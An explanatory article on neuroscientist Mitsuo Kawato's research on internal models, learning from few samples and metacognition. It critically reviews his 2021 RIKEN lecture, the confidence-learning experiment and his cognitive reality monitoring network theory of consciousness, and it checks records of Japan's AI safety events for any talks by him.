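# Mitsuo Kawato's brain-based arguments about AI and Japan's AI safety community

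## Who Mitsuo Kawato is, and what the event records show

Mitsuo Kawato (born 1953) is a Japanese computational neuroscientist, meaning that he uses mathematics and computer programs to describe how the brain processes information. He has spent most of his career at the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International (ATR), a research company near Kyoto, and is best known for theories of how the brain learns to control movement. He later studied metacognition, the monitoring and judging of one's own thinking, such as knowing how sure one is of an answer. In *脳が少数サンプルから学習する仕組み* ("How the brain learns from a small number of samples"), Kawato (2021) suggested that metacognition will also be important in the learning algorithms of next-generation AI.

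The suggestion would appeal to people who worry about AI safety, since a machine that can tell when it may be wrong sounds safer. Japan has had an organised community of such people since 2023. Whether Kawato has spoken to them about AI is a separate question from what he has said about it.

### Career and research

Kawato earned a bachelor's degree in physics at Tokyo University in 1976, then moved to biophysical engineering at Osaka University, where he finished a doctorate in 1981 and taught until he joined ATR in 1988. He rose there from senior researcher to director of the Computational Neuroscience Laboratories in 2003 and of the institute's brain research group in 2010, according to *Mitsuo Kawato*, a curriculum vitae from the Japan Science and Technology Agency. His awards include the Asahi Prize (2006) and the Gabor Award (2008). The Gabor Award is relevant here because it came from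 the International Neural Network Society, whose members build artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's AI.

His early work was on how the brain controls movement. To reach for a cup, the brain has to turn a goal (the hand at the cup) into commands to the muscles, and signals from the eye and the arm come back too late to steer a fast movement. Kawato argues that the brain holds internal models, which are learned copies of how the body or the world behaves. One kind, the inverse model, works backwards from the desired movement to the commands that would produce it.

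Kawato's theory of feedback-error learning explains how the brain could acquire an inverse model without being given the right commands. It starts with a crude controller that reacts to the gap between where the limb is and where it should be. The correcting command also serves as a teaching signal, which the inverse model uses to adjust itself. With practice, the corrections shrink and the inverse model takes over. From 1996 to 2001 Kawato led a national research project on these ideas. According to JST's *KAWATO Dynamic Brain*, the project's biological studies of eye movement showed that a particular part of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, is an inverse model of the mechanics of the eye. The project also extended internal models from movement to cognition, and Kawato and a colleague later used them in the brain network they proposed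 for metacognition.

Robots have been part of this research throughout. In a keynote to Kyoto residents, Kawato (2018) described the method as writing a brain mechanism as a computer program, putting the program into the head of a humanoid robot, and seeing whether the robot can act and learn as a person does.

More recently, Kawato has worked on psychiatry, using a technique called decoded neurofeedback. A person lies in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. A machine-learning program trained to recognise a target pattern of activity, such as the one that goes with seeing a snake, scores how closely the person's brain activity matches it. The person sees only the score, or earns money according to it, and tries to raise it without knowing what it stands for. The advantage for someone with a phobia of snakes is that the treatment can work on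 the brain's response to them without showing any.

University of Bath's *The IEEE Brain AI for Neurotechnology Workshop speakers* (2024) includes Kawato's own summary of his research programme. He reports that a double-blind randomised trial found decoded neurofeedback an effective and less distressing alternative to conventional exposure therapy. He also reports a brain-scan database covering many sites and disorders, which he calls the world's largest of its kind, a method of correcting for differences between hospitals' scanners, and a diagnostic marker for major depression. The group then used machine learning to sort depression into subtypes and predict how each would respond to SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant. The summary gives no patient numbers or effect sizes, so it is better evidence of what Kawato works on than of how well the treatments perform. The metacognition experiment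 that he presented at RIKEN, Japan's national research institute, used a technique closely related to decoded neurofeedback.

### AI alignment and AI safety

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider work of preventing harm from AI. For example, a system that does exactly what a criminal asks follows its user's intentions but is still a safety problem.

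The phrase "people intend" does not specify which people. *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024) presents two answers. According to an international scientific report published by the British government, an AI system's goals should match its developer's values and intentions. Tan Zhi Xuan, a doctoral student at MIT, holds instead that AI systems should "robustly act in our collective interests". Koichi Takahashi chairs the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit that builds a research community on alignment, and he wants the field to be broader than either definition. Besides aligning today's models and controlling more capable future ones, he would include designing a harmonious society in which people and many AI systems live together.

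Takahashi's map of the relevant research runs from red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) to artificial consciousness, a topic on which two ALIGN members, Ryota Kanai and Ippei Fujisawa, had written a preprint. Kawato regards metacognition as closely tied to consciousness, so his work could fit on that map. This is an inference from Takahashi's and Kawato's slides, and Takahashi's do not mention Kawato.

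### The Japanese events and their speakers

Japanese academics and officials were discussing AI governance well before ChatGPT. Takahashi dates the first academic meetings to about 2015 and the communications ministry's draft guidelines for AI research to 2017. Most attention went to immediate risks such as bias, privacy and copyright. Few people in Japan worked on alignment or the long-term dangers of more capable systems. Takahashi calls this a missed opportunity for a country that has many researchers and is the only G7 member in Asia.

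Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, and Araya, a Tokyo company that works on AI and neuroscience under Kanai, made an early attempt to change this by holding the Japan Alignment Conference in Tokyo on 11 and 12 March 2023. Their announcement, *Japan AI Alignment Conference*, gives the aim as introducing Japanese AI researchers to the problem of controlling AI, and Western researchers to different thinking about safety from Japan. Conjecture and Araya (2023) put attendance at 30 to 40 and listed ten institutions. The list omits ATR but includes RIKEN, where Kawato had been a special adviser to the AI centre since 2018. The institutions' names alone do not show who attended.

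The *JAC2023 Agenda* (2023) lists the main speakers, including Connor Leahy of Conjecture, the Skype engineer and philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI. It also includes a half-hour slot for "research directions from Japanese participants", without naming the presenters, and a morning of lightning talks that participants were to propose themselves. Kanai offered one on consciousness and intelligence. Kawato could have spoken briefly in either session, though nothing suggests that he did.

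AI Safety Tokyo, which runs a weekly seminar, was founded in January 2023, according to its *自己紹介* ("About us"). Takahashi and colleagues established ALIGN later that year, though his June 2024 slides give the date as "Sep. 2024", evidently a slip for 2023. By June 2024 ALIGN had about 100 active members on its online workspace, study groups and a webinar series. Its stated objective for the next year and a half was to make alignment and safety a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan. Kawato is not among the officers and advisers whom Takahashi names.

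Kawato is also not the guest in any of the webinars whose speakers are known. ALIGN invited Tan to the second. For the thirteenth, in January 2025, ALIGN (2025) announced Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit, and for the fourteenth, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI agents. The speakers for at least eleven other episodes are not known.

AI Safety Tokyo and the company Noeon Research, with ALIGN as a partner, then organised the Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS 2024) in Tokyo on 5 and 6 April 2024. This small academic meeting was held in English, with 18 talks and 105 people attending in person, including speakers. Only about a fifth of them were native speakers of Japanese. Before the event, AI Safety 東京's *TAIS 2024* (2024) promised access to Japanese specialities often overlooked abroad, including consciousness, which could have brought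 in a researcher like Kawato. The organisers' later summary makes this look less likely, since it sorts the talks into six research agendas and none is neuroscience. Three concern understanding or supervising trained AI systems, two concern the theory of agents and their incentives, and the last is artificial life.

In that summary, the organisers named nine of their 19 speakers, including Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Noah Siegel of Google DeepMind, but not Kawato. Because ten speakers are unnamed, the omission is only weak evidence that he did not attend.

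The next event is much better documented. On 30 June 2024 a full-day Open Forum on AI Governance took place in Yokohama, at the start of the World Congress on Computational Intelligence, a large international AI conference. The Japanese flyer from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), *AIガバナンス公開フォーラム* (2024), lists ALIGN first among the hosts. OIST's *WCCI 2024 Open Forum on AI Governance* (2024) gives the complete programme, with eleven speakers. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers to have warned of catastrophic risks, spoke by video link. Takahashi presented ALIGN, and Akiko Murakami presented the government's new AI Safety Institute. Kawato is not listed as a speaker, a discussion coordinator or one of the eight co-organisers.

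He had ties to the people who ran the forum. Its hosts included RIKEN's AI centre, where he was an adviser, and the Japanese and international neural network societies, both of which had given him awards. Kenji Doya was a co-organiser, and Kawato had used Doya's work with Jun Morimoto, on a robot that learned to stand up, as an example in his RIKEN lecture. Kawato was also listed as the keynote speaker of a different workshop, on brain technology, at the same congress.

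Takahashi planned for ALIGN to follow with its own large event on 9 September 2024, bringing together people from universities, industry and government. A symposium to celebrate ALIGN's founding did take place, and it was very probably this event. Shoka Kadoi wrote online the next day that representatives of ALIGN, the AI Safety Institute and the industry's AI Governance Association had all said they wanted to work together, but did not name any speakers. The community has remained active, with a second TAIS conference in April 2025 and, from January 2026, an ALIGN chapter devoted to the coexistence of humans and AI.

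No known record shows Kawato giving a talk at any of these events.

### Kawato's documented talks

Kawato's talks that are on record were for other audiences. His Kyoto keynote of fiscal 2018 was part of the city's lifelong-learning programme, and he suited it to that audience. He said that brain science and information technology had made real what people once thought were supernatural powers, and acknowledged that this made him sound like a pseudo-scientist. He compared telekinesis to brain-machine interfaces, which move objects by thought alone, teleportation to robots that let a person communicate from afar, and telepathy to programs that read the contents of the mind from brain activity.

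Kawato's 2024 talk in Yokohama was about "AI-based precision psychiatry", the research on depression, phobias and neurofeedback. The University of Bath page spells his name "Kowato", so a search for his name may miss the talk. The summary describes AI as a medical tool for sorting patients and choosing treatments. It does not mention the risks of AI or what machines could learn from brains.

A more recent programme, the Science Council of Japan's *脳と生成AI* (2026) ("The brain and generative AI"), deals more directly with AI. It describes a public symposium in Tokyo on 26 September 2026, with lectures on the brain and AI as two systems of intelligence, on understanding the brain and diagnosing generative AI, and on generative models in both brains and AI. Doya, who had co-organised the Yokohama forum, was among the speakers. Kawato chaired the special lecture by Shun'ichi Amari, a pioneer of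 the mathematics of neural networks. The programme still lists Kawato as director of ATR's brain research laboratories, but it includes no talk by him, so it doesn't show what he now thinks about generative AI.

On 23 March 2021, Kawato gave a special lecture at RIKEN's Center for Advanced Intelligence Project about how a brain can learn a complex task from a few hundred trials. It is the best-documented case of him telling AI researchers what their field lacks.

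## The 2021 lecture on learning from few examples

Kawato gave the lecture at a meeting where the RIKEN centre reported its results. The subject was already of interest to the centre, since its director, Masashi Sugiyama, showed slides that day in which he placed machine learning from limited information in the field's near future.

Kawato begins with the "expectations and confusion" around the AI boom. He writes that if AI means an artificial reproduction of human intelligence, no such thing exists. Engineers have copied small pieces of human intelligence one at a time: arithmetic, deduction with symbols, memory, search and, more recently, induction from big data. At the time of the lecture, they had not copied learning to move, forming concepts, creating symbols, the limbic system (brain structures involved in emotion), attention, consciousness or episodic memory (memory of particular events).

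Parts of this list were debatable even then. In *The neural and cognitive architecture for learning from a small sample*, Cortese, De Martino and Kawato (2018) had already described machine-learning systems that attend to the relevant words of a sentence, and others that use an external memory. They objected that the machine versions differ from the human ones. For example, AI memory usually stores everything, while people also benefit from forgetting. In the lecture, Kawato uses the list to argue that neuroscience still has something to offer AI, then concentrates on one gap, learning from small samples.

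### The argument from falling robots

Kawato's example is the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, an American contest in which robots had to perform tasks such as climbing stairs and getting out of a car. Most of them fell over and the rest were very slow. He attributes this to a lack of training trials, because humanoid robots are hard to simulate and break when they fall. He concludes that deep neural networks "can't be used" for them.

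Tokuda, Hoang and Kawato (2017), in *New insights into olivo-cerebellar circuits for learning from a small training sample*, give the argument in full. Go programs had learned from tens of millions of simulated games, and a simulated game of Go is exactly like a real one. If the position, speed and acceleration of each joint in a 100-joint humanoid robot can each take only ten values, the robot has 10^300 possible states, about 10^128 times as many as a Go board. The paper also uses a rule of thumb that a learning system needs about ten training samples for each quantity it can adjust, so a robot limited to 100 trials should adjust only about ten quantities.

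By the same rule, a brain with 10^14 synapses (connections between neurons) would need 10^15 trials. At 100 seconds a trial, that would take about as long as the Earth has existed. Yet infants learn to walk after roughly 10,000 falls.

### The formula e = d/(2n)

In his slides, Kawato expresses the problem as e = d/(2n), where d is the number of dimensions to be learned, n is the number of training samples, and e is the generalisation error, meaning how far a system's predictions on new cases fall short of the best possible. Since an animal or a robot can do little to increase n, he writes that the only option is to reduce d.

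The formula comes from statistics. Suppose a model has one best setting of its d adjustable parameters, and the error rises in every direction from there like the sides of a bowl. Chance variation in the n samples pushes the estimate of each parameter slightly away from its best value. In units scaled to the bowl's curvature, the square of that distance averages 1/n. The error rises by half the squared distance, so each parameter adds an average of 1/(2n), and all d parameters add d/(2n).

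With n = 100 and d = 1,000, the formula gives 5. With d = 10, it gives 0.05. The error is a statistical distance between predicted and true probabilities, so 0.05 does not mean that 5% of answers are wrong. The derivation assumes many more samples than parameters, but with d = 1,000 there are ten parameters for every sample, so the 5 means only that there are far too few data for the method. The same is true of the error of about 10^9 that Cortese and colleagues calculated from 10^11 neurons and 100 samples.

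The formula also assumes a single best setting of the parameters, but in a neural network many different settings can compute the same function. Statisticians call such models singular. In *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007), the mathematician Sumio Watanabe gives a more general result, that the error approaches λ/n. In ordinary models λ is d/2, which gives Kawato's formula, d/(2n). In singular models λ is smaller than d/2, as *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains, and *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) argues that λ is the right way to count a deep network's effective parameters. Cortese and colleagues cite Watanabe's theory of singular problems for d/(2n), but that formula is the special case for models that are not singular.

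So we can't work out how many samples a brain needs from its number of neurons or synapses alone. Watanabe's theory doesn't settle how many today's AI needs either, because it covers Bayesian prediction, which averages over all plausible parameter settings. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the theory also predicts the solutions found by gradient descent, the usual training method.

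Kawato knew that the formula had limits. Later in 2021, he and Cortese called it a classical estimate in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI* and noted that newer estimates, prompted by the success of deep learning, require far fewer samples. They then appealed to common sense, a weaker basis than a theorem, to argue that a machine with hundreds of thousands of parameters should need hundreds of thousands of samples. The reasonable version of the argument is that anything that learns from few samples must have a small *effective* d, and that nobody knows exactly how brains achieve it.

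### Five ways to reduce d

Kawato's slides list five possible answers.

A **sparse prior** is an assumption, made before learning starts, that most inputs are irrelevant. Kawato's group uses it to read brain scans. In the experiment described below, the program selected 63 voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) from an average of 4,443 in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

**Hierarchical reinforcement learning.** Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. In the hierarchical version, an upper level plans in coarse steps and a lower level works out the details of each step, so neither has to search the whole problem. Morimoto and Doya's robot learned to stand up this way.

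Neurons that fire in synchrony act like a single neuron, which lowers d. Tokuda and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum uses this to adjust d as it learns. The neurons that send error signals to the cerebellum are electrically connected to one another. Early in learning, when errors are large, strong connections keep these neurons synchronised, and learning is fast but crude. As errors shrink, the connections weaken, the neurons fire separately and d rises, which allows finer corrections. In a simulation of a two-joint arm, gradually weakening the connections sped up learning.

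The brain could divide a large problem among many small internal models, each handling one kind of situation. In Kawato's version, called MOSAIC, each module pairs an inverse model with a forward model, which predicts the result of a command.

**Higher cognitive functions.** Attention selects some features of a scene, episodic memory similarly selects moments in time, and concepts replace many details with one summary. Cortese and colleagues propose that metacognition both selects and summarises. In their model, many loops connect the cortex to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. The loops search in parallel for a useful description of the task, and the one that predicts reward most accurately wins. A sense of certainty could speed up this search by showing which descriptions are worth keeping.

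Only some of these methods reduce d in the strict sense, which is the number of parameters a system has to fit. Dividing a problem among modules can increase that number, though each module has less to learn. The formula is best read as a reason to look for such methods, but it cannot show that any particular one works, so the evidence for metacognition has to come from experiments.

### The gambling experiment

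The lecture's main evidence is an experiment reported in *Unconscious reinforcement learning of hidden brain states supported by confidence* (Cortese, Lau and Kawato, 2020). The researchers wanted a task that people could not solve with inherited or prior knowledge, so they made the right answer depend on each participant's own brain activity.

In the first session, participants lay in an fMRI scanner and watched moving dots. They said whether the dots were drifting left or right and rated their confidence from 1 (a pure guess) to 4 (certain). The researchers used the scans to train a decoder, a program that classifies brain activity as "left" or "right". For nine participants, the decoder used activity in the visual cortex and was right about 70% of the time. For the other nine, it used activity in the prefrontal cortex and was right about 66% of the time.

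About a week later, the 18 participants came back for three daily sessions of gambling. Each trial began with a blank screen, and the decoder classified the brain activity from that period as "left" or "right". Participants then watched dots move at random for eight seconds. They again judged the direction and rated their confidence, although there was no direction to see, before choosing option A or B. The decoder's classification determined which option had an 80% chance of paying 30 yen and which had a 20% chance. Participants knew only that they should try to earn as much as possible.

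Participants would have chosen the better option half the time by guessing. They chose it on about 52% of trials in the first session, which was not significantly different from guessing, and on about 54% in the second, which was (P = 0.003). The improvement between the two sessions was not significant. In the third session, the dots began to show the direction that the decoder had read, 16 of the 18 participants worked out the rule, and the share of trials on which they chose the better option rose to 71%.

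The abstract reports that people "can solve the task within two hundred trials and errors". This wording is generous, because at 54% a participant wins about two more gambles in every hundred than someone who guesses, worth about 70 yen. The result is still surprising, because the participants did not know that their brain activity mattered. In the second session they also did better than they would have by repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss.

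It is less clear how large a problem the participants solved. Kawato's closing slide puts its size on the order of 10^10, but the decoders used an average of only 80 voxels in the visual cortex and 63 in the prefrontal cortex, and sorted the activity into two classes. The researchers acknowledge that the task could be called simple in principle, but reply that the participants' brains had no information about which voxels counted, or when. That is fair, but the size of the search doesn't show how much anyone learned.

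### What confidence had to do with it

The researchers found three links between metacognition and learning. One is that participants whose confidence had more closely matched their accuracy in the first session did better at gambling a week later (r = 0.56, P = 0.017). With only 18 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

From trial to trial in the second session, each extra point of confidence also came with an increase of nearly five percentage points in the rate of good choices. The first session showed no such effect.

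The last link concerns the brain and involves the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. In the standard model that the researchers used, a learner keeps an estimate Q of what each action is worth in each state. After a reward r, it updates the estimate:

Q(state, action) ← Q(state, action) + α × (r − Q(state, action))

The term r − Q is the prediction error, and α sets how fast the learner updates Q. When the errors are small, the learner has little left to learn. The researchers decoded confidence from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in deliberate decisions, and the size of the prediction error from the basal ganglia. High confidence tended to go with small errors, and this relationship grew stronger over the three sessions.

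This is the least secure of the three. The decoder for prediction errors was right only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For each participant, the researchers also tried nine time points for reading confidence and kept the one that gave the strongest link, which inflates the result. They had trained the prediction-error decoder on data from the third session, so a stronger link in that session is partly to be expected.

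None of this shows that confidence helps people learn, because learning might produce confidence, or a third factor such as alertness might improve both. The researchers call the study correlational and say they cannot entirely rule out that confidence merely reflects a successful search. They lean towards a causal role because metacognitive ability came first and because winning the previous gamble did not raise confidence. The first reason is suggestive, but people who judge their own accuracy well may simply be more attentive in general.

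Descriptions for wider audiences made stronger claims than the paper. A 2020 press release from Kawato's institute said that metacognition had proved *necessary* for learning complex problems from few samples. In the lecture, Kawato says that it plays an important role, which is closer to the paper. But another of his slides says that *consciousness* makes such learning possible. The experiment gives little support for that, since its main finding is that people can learn from brain activity they are unaware of.

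A direct test would be to change people's confidence and measure whether their learning changes too. The group already had a way to change confidence. In *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, Cortese, Amano and Koizumi (2016) used decoded neurofeedback to raise and lower it while accuracy stayed the same. The 2020 experiment did not manipulate confidence in this way.

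The group's next study did intervene in the brain, but it targeted value rather than confidence. In *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) had volunteers learn rules that linked visual features to outcomes. As the volunteers learned, they relied more on abstract descriptions that left out irrelevant features, and became more accurate and more confident. The researchers then used neurofeedback to attach value to the brain activity that represented the useful features, and, as Kawato's institute announced, this made people use abstraction more. The study is good evidence that a sense of value helps the brain simplify a problem. It doesn't show that confidence does the same, since confidence rose here as a result of learning.

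Later work has not closed the gap. KAKEN's *Metacognitive control of the neural signals that shape behaviour changes*, a record in Japan's database of research grants, covers a project by Cortese and Kawato that runs from 2022 to 2027. It includes a 2023 study by Huu Hoang, Kawato and colleagues, which found that synchrony in the cerebellum reduces the dimensions of reinforcement learning, but this supports a different item on Kawato's list. At the time of the latest progress report, the project's study linking learning and metacognition was still in preparation and its neurofeedback experiment was being designed. ATR's *Metacognition and Adaptive Behaviour*, a poster about research under the same grant, presents it as a hypothesis that metacognition helps people learn.

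### Humanoid robots since the lecture

Kawato's claim that deep networks can't be used for humanoid robots has turned out to be wrong. Deep networks now control humanoid robots that pick up and handle objects, and developers use general-purpose language models to plan robots' tasks.

A robot's network can first learn from text, images, simulations and other robots, and then need only a little practice on a new task. It was a mistake to assume that the network has to learn everything from that robot's own trials. In June 2025, Google DeepMind said in "Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices" that its model could adapt to new tasks with as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations. By the rule of thumb in Tokuda and colleagues' paper, that many demonstrations are enough to train only about ten parameters from scratch.

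Part of Kawato's argument still holds. Trials on real robots remain slow and expensive, and developers made up for the shortage with large amounts of data from other sources. His formula may help explain why this works, if earlier training leaves a network with only a few dimensions still to learn. Handling objects also demands less balance from a robot than the stairs and sand of the DARPA contest did. But the robots' success weakens the inference from "robots have few trials" to "AI needs what the brain has", because engineers found another solution. Cortese and colleagues had allowed for something like this in 2018, when they noted that machines may be able to bypass some of the brain's constraints.

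Kawato's slides do not mention alignment or AI safety. His case for metacognition is that it would help machines learn faster. He and his colleagues came closest to the subject in a short ethics note in the 2020 press release. The note said that understanding how people learn from few samples is harmless in itself, but that problems could arise if someone used that knowledge to build AI that rivals humans.

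## The proposed brain network for monitoring one's own models

The gambling experiment linked confidence to learning but didn't show how one could help the other. Seven months after the lecture, Kawato and Cortese published a possible mechanism in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*. In their theory, the brain holds many internal models, and a network in the prefrontal cortex, which they call the cognitive reality monitoring network (CRMN), tracks how well each one works. The results determine which models the brain relies on and which it trains. They argue that the CRMN also produces metacognition and consciousness.

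### Learning to hold the gaze steady

The theory grew out of Kawato's work on the cerebellum. A simple case is the reflex that keeps a person's gaze steady. Someone who turns her head while reading a sign must turn her eyes the opposite way, or the letters will blur. Balance organs in the inner ear detect the head's rotation, and a chain of three neurons passes the signal to the eye muscles. This chain is fast but fixed. The flocculus, a part of the cerebellum, works alongside it and adds a correction that can change with experience.

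Suppose she gets new glasses that magnify the scene. Her eyes now turn too little, so the image slips across the retina. Kawato, Ohmae and colleagues (2020), in *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum*, describe how this slip trains the flocculus. Its output cells, called Purkinje cells, each add up thousands of inputs, and a separate nerve fibre brings each cell an error signal. The strength of each input connection then changes as follows:

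change in strength = −2ε × (error fibre's firing rate − its resting rate) × input's activity

Here ε sets the speed of learning, and the resting rate is about one spike a second. Active connections weaken when the error fibre fires faster than that and strengthen when it fires more slowly. Inactive connections stay the same, because they did not contribute to the error. These changes reduce the slip over many head turns.

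The flocculus and the three-neuron chain together make up an inverse model. Forward models, which predict the result of a command, are easier to train because the brain can compare the prediction with what happens. The inverse model needs Kawato's feedback-error learning, in which a crude controller supplies the teaching signal. Here that controller is a slower reflex that makes the eyes follow a moving scene. It converts the slip of the image on the retina into an error in the muscle command.

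The best evidence for inverse models in the cerebellum comes from eye movements like these, where the Purkinje cells' inputs match sensory signals and their outputs match motor commands. The evidence is less clear for other movements. Two monkey studies were designed to tell forward and inverse models apart, and one favoured forward models while the other favoured inverse models. Kawato and colleagues suggest that the movements in the study that favoured forward models were too slow to need an inverse model.

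### Many pairs, in parallel and in layers

Kawato's modular model, MOSAIC, has a rule for choosing among its pairs of models. A full carton of milk, for example, needs a different command from an empty one, and a person may not know whether a carton is full until she lifts it. The forward model in each pair predicts what will happen, and the pair with the best prediction gets the largest responsibility signal, a weight that sets how much the pair contributes to the movement. The same weight scales the error that trains each pair, so handling an empty carton barely changes what the brain has learned about full ones.

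In 1993, Kawato and two colleagues proposed that vision also uses paired forward and inverse models. In their account, connections from lower to higher visual areas act as an inverse model, which makes a quick guess at the objects, surfaces and lighting that caused an image. Connections in the other direction act as a generative model, which predicts the image those causes would produce. The brain can then correct its guess by comparing the predicted image with the actual one. A generative model is a forward model applied to perception, so Kawato and Cortese call this a generative-inverse model pair.

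In the CRMN, these pairs are arranged in parallel for different senses and tasks, and in layers from raw to abstract. In the motor system, for example, a high level might set the goal of moving the hand to a cup. Each level's command then becomes the goal of the level below, down to the muscles.

### How the network weighs the pairs

The network's first input is the mismatch between the two models in each pair. If a pair suits the situation and has learned well, its models should agree. In a sensory area, the mismatch is the distance between the inverse model's estimate, x, and the generative model's estimate, x̂. In a motor area, it is the distance between the desired state and the state the forward model predicts. A large mismatch can mean that at least one model is poor or that the pair is irrelevant, as a pair for foot movements would be during a task for the eyes.

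MOSAIC evaluates its pairs by comparing their predictions with the outside world. Kawato and Cortese think this would be practically impossible in a brain with many layers, but that each layer can check for agreement by itself. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, however, because two models could share a mistake.

The second input, the reward prediction error (δ), gives some protection against this because it depends on what actually happens. Each pair's description of the situation feeds a loop through the basal ganglia, which predicts reward from that description, so a brain with 10,000 descriptions would make 10,000 predictions at once. The reward prediction error is the difference between the predicted and actual reward.

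The network adds the two inputs to get what Kawato and Cortese call the cognitive prediction error, e. In their notation, i is the sense or module and k is the level:

eᵢₖ² = ‖xᵢₖ − x̂ᵢₖ‖² + w δᵢₖ²

The factor w sets how much reward counts. For motor pairs, the desired state replaces xᵢₖ. The network then converts the errors into shares that add up to 1:

Lᵢₖ = exp(−eᵢₖ²/σ²) / (sum of exp(−e²/σ²) over all pairs)

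A small error gives a large share, and a smaller σ² makes the differences between shares sharper. At low and middle levels, the responsibility signal λ is simply L. At high levels, the network multiplies L by a prior, λ̂:

λᵢₖ = λ̂ᵢₖ × Lᵢₖ

The prior is the network's advance guess about which pairs will be useful. The network makes this guess from abstract descriptions of the situation, without using the errors. The prior can start out flat or random, and the network trains it to match the responsibility signals.

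Pairs with high responsibility have more influence on what a person perceives and does, and learn more. The paper gives no equation for how responsibility affects learning, though MOSAIC's rule of multiplying each pair's error by its responsibility would fit. Kawato and Cortese argue that this selection explains learning from few examples, because the brain needs to train only a few pairs and the prefrontal cortex handles a small summary of what they represent.

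The final step measures how evenly responsibility is spread, using entropy:

S = −Σ λᵢₖ ln λᵢₖ

For example, suppose an animal is trying to detect a predator by smell in total darkness. The numbers here are invented: there are only three pairs, σ² is 0.25 and the prior has no effect.

| Pair | Squared error, e² | exp(−e²/0.25) | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.2 | 0.449 | 0.96 |
| Touch | 1.0 | 0.018 | 0.04 |
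| Vision | 1.5 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The entropy is about 0.20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the three errors were equal, each pair would have a responsibility of one third and the entropy would be 1.10, the highest possible for three pairs.

Kawato and Cortese say that when one responsibility signal is much larger than the rest, so that entropy is low, the agent becomes conscious of what the corresponding pair represents. If the signals are all about equal, neither metacognition nor consciousness arises. In their account, metacognition concerns the responsibility of one process, while consciousness depends on the entropy across all of them.

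### Problems with the formulas

Kawato and Cortese do not give values for σ² or w, or say how low the entropy must be for consciousness. These choices affect the result. With σ² at 1 instead of 0.25, the same three errors give an entropy of 0.96, close to the maximum.

The shares also measure only how good each pair is relative to the others. Adding 10 to every squared error in the example would leave the responsibilities and the entropy unchanged. Kawato and Cortese interpret high entropy as a sign that all the modules are unsuitable, but it would be just as high if all of them worked equally well. An agent whose models were all badly wrong could still have low entropy if one was less wrong than the rest.

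A related problem arises when several pairs do well. If vision fitted as well as smell in the example, the entropy would rise to 0.78, which suggests that an animal would be less conscious when two senses worked than when one did. Kawato and Cortese also write that consciousness needs high responsibility throughout the hierarchy, from raw sensations to abstract descriptions, which is impossible if the responsibilities across all levels must add up to 1. Calculating them separately for each level would avoid this problem.

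Multiplying by the prior causes a smaller problem, because the responsibilities then no longer add up to 1. If every prior were 0.01, three equal pairs would have an entropy of only 0.06, which would wrongly count as a sign of awareness. Rescaling the responsibilities would fix this. None of these problems rules out the general idea, but anyone who wanted to build the network would have to solve them first.

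### The evidence

Kawato and Cortese rely mainly on the gambling experiment by Cortese and colleagues. They cite the links between confidence and learning, and also the areas where brain activity tracked reward prediction errors. These areas were spread across the whole brain on the first day, but narrowed over the next two days to a few, including the basal ganglia and the prefrontal cortex. One would expect this if the brain tried many pairs and then settled on a few.

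They write that their model "basically reproduces" the experimental data, but the paper contains no simulation. Later they say only that the results are compatible with the model, which is more accurate. They also say that the link between confidence and prediction errors inspired their account of consciousness, so it can't be an independent test of that account.

The theory offers an explanation for why the brain activity trained in decoded neurofeedback can be strong enough to change people's behaviour without becoming conscious. Kawato and Cortese suggest that the target area receives no matching signals from the levels above and below. Its two models therefore disagree, its responsibility stays low and the pattern does not become conscious. However, low responsibility should also mean little learning, and these experiments work because people learn.

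They apply similar reasoning to the sense of agency, the feeling that one is causing a movement. When someone watches a video of an arm moving, the models in her visual pairs agree, so she sees the arm. The models in her motor pairs disagree because she gave no command, so the movement does not feel like her own. The reasoning also fits blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can correctly guess things about objects they do not consciously see. Kawato and Cortese suggest that weak signals from the eyes are enough to guide the guesses but not to make the visual models agree.

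Mental imagery fits the theory less well, since many people have vivid mental images without matching input from the eyes. Kawato and Cortese suggest that signals circulating between middle levels of the hierarchy can sometimes make the models agree. That is possible, but it lets the theory explain both people who experience mental images and people who don't. Researchers could test this explanation if they could measure the circulating signals separately.

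### Comparison with other theories of consciousness

Cortese and Kawato (2024), in *The cognitive reality monitoring network and theories of consciousness*, compare the CRMN with four better-known theories.

| Theory | What makes a state conscious | How the CRMN differs |
|---|---|---|
| Global neuronal workspace | Information suddenly becomes available across the brain | Two-way communication between the prefrontal cortex and the selected pair is enough |
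| Recurrent processing | Signals circulate within and between sensory areas | The prefrontal cortex is also necessary |
| Higher-order theory | The brain represents its own sensory state | It specifies what the prefrontal cortex monitors |
| Integrated information | The system has the right causal structure | It starts from what a brain needs to learn, instead of from axioms |

They judge the theories by three questions from the neuroscientist David Marr: what problem the system solves, what steps it uses, and what physical parts carry them out. In their view, only the CRMN answers all three. The problem it solves is how to maximise fitness through learning from rewards, its steps are the calculations above, and its parts are the layers of the cortex, the basal ganglia and the prefrontal cortex. They find that recurrent processing theory doesn't state a problem, and they leave all three entries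 for integrated information theory blank.

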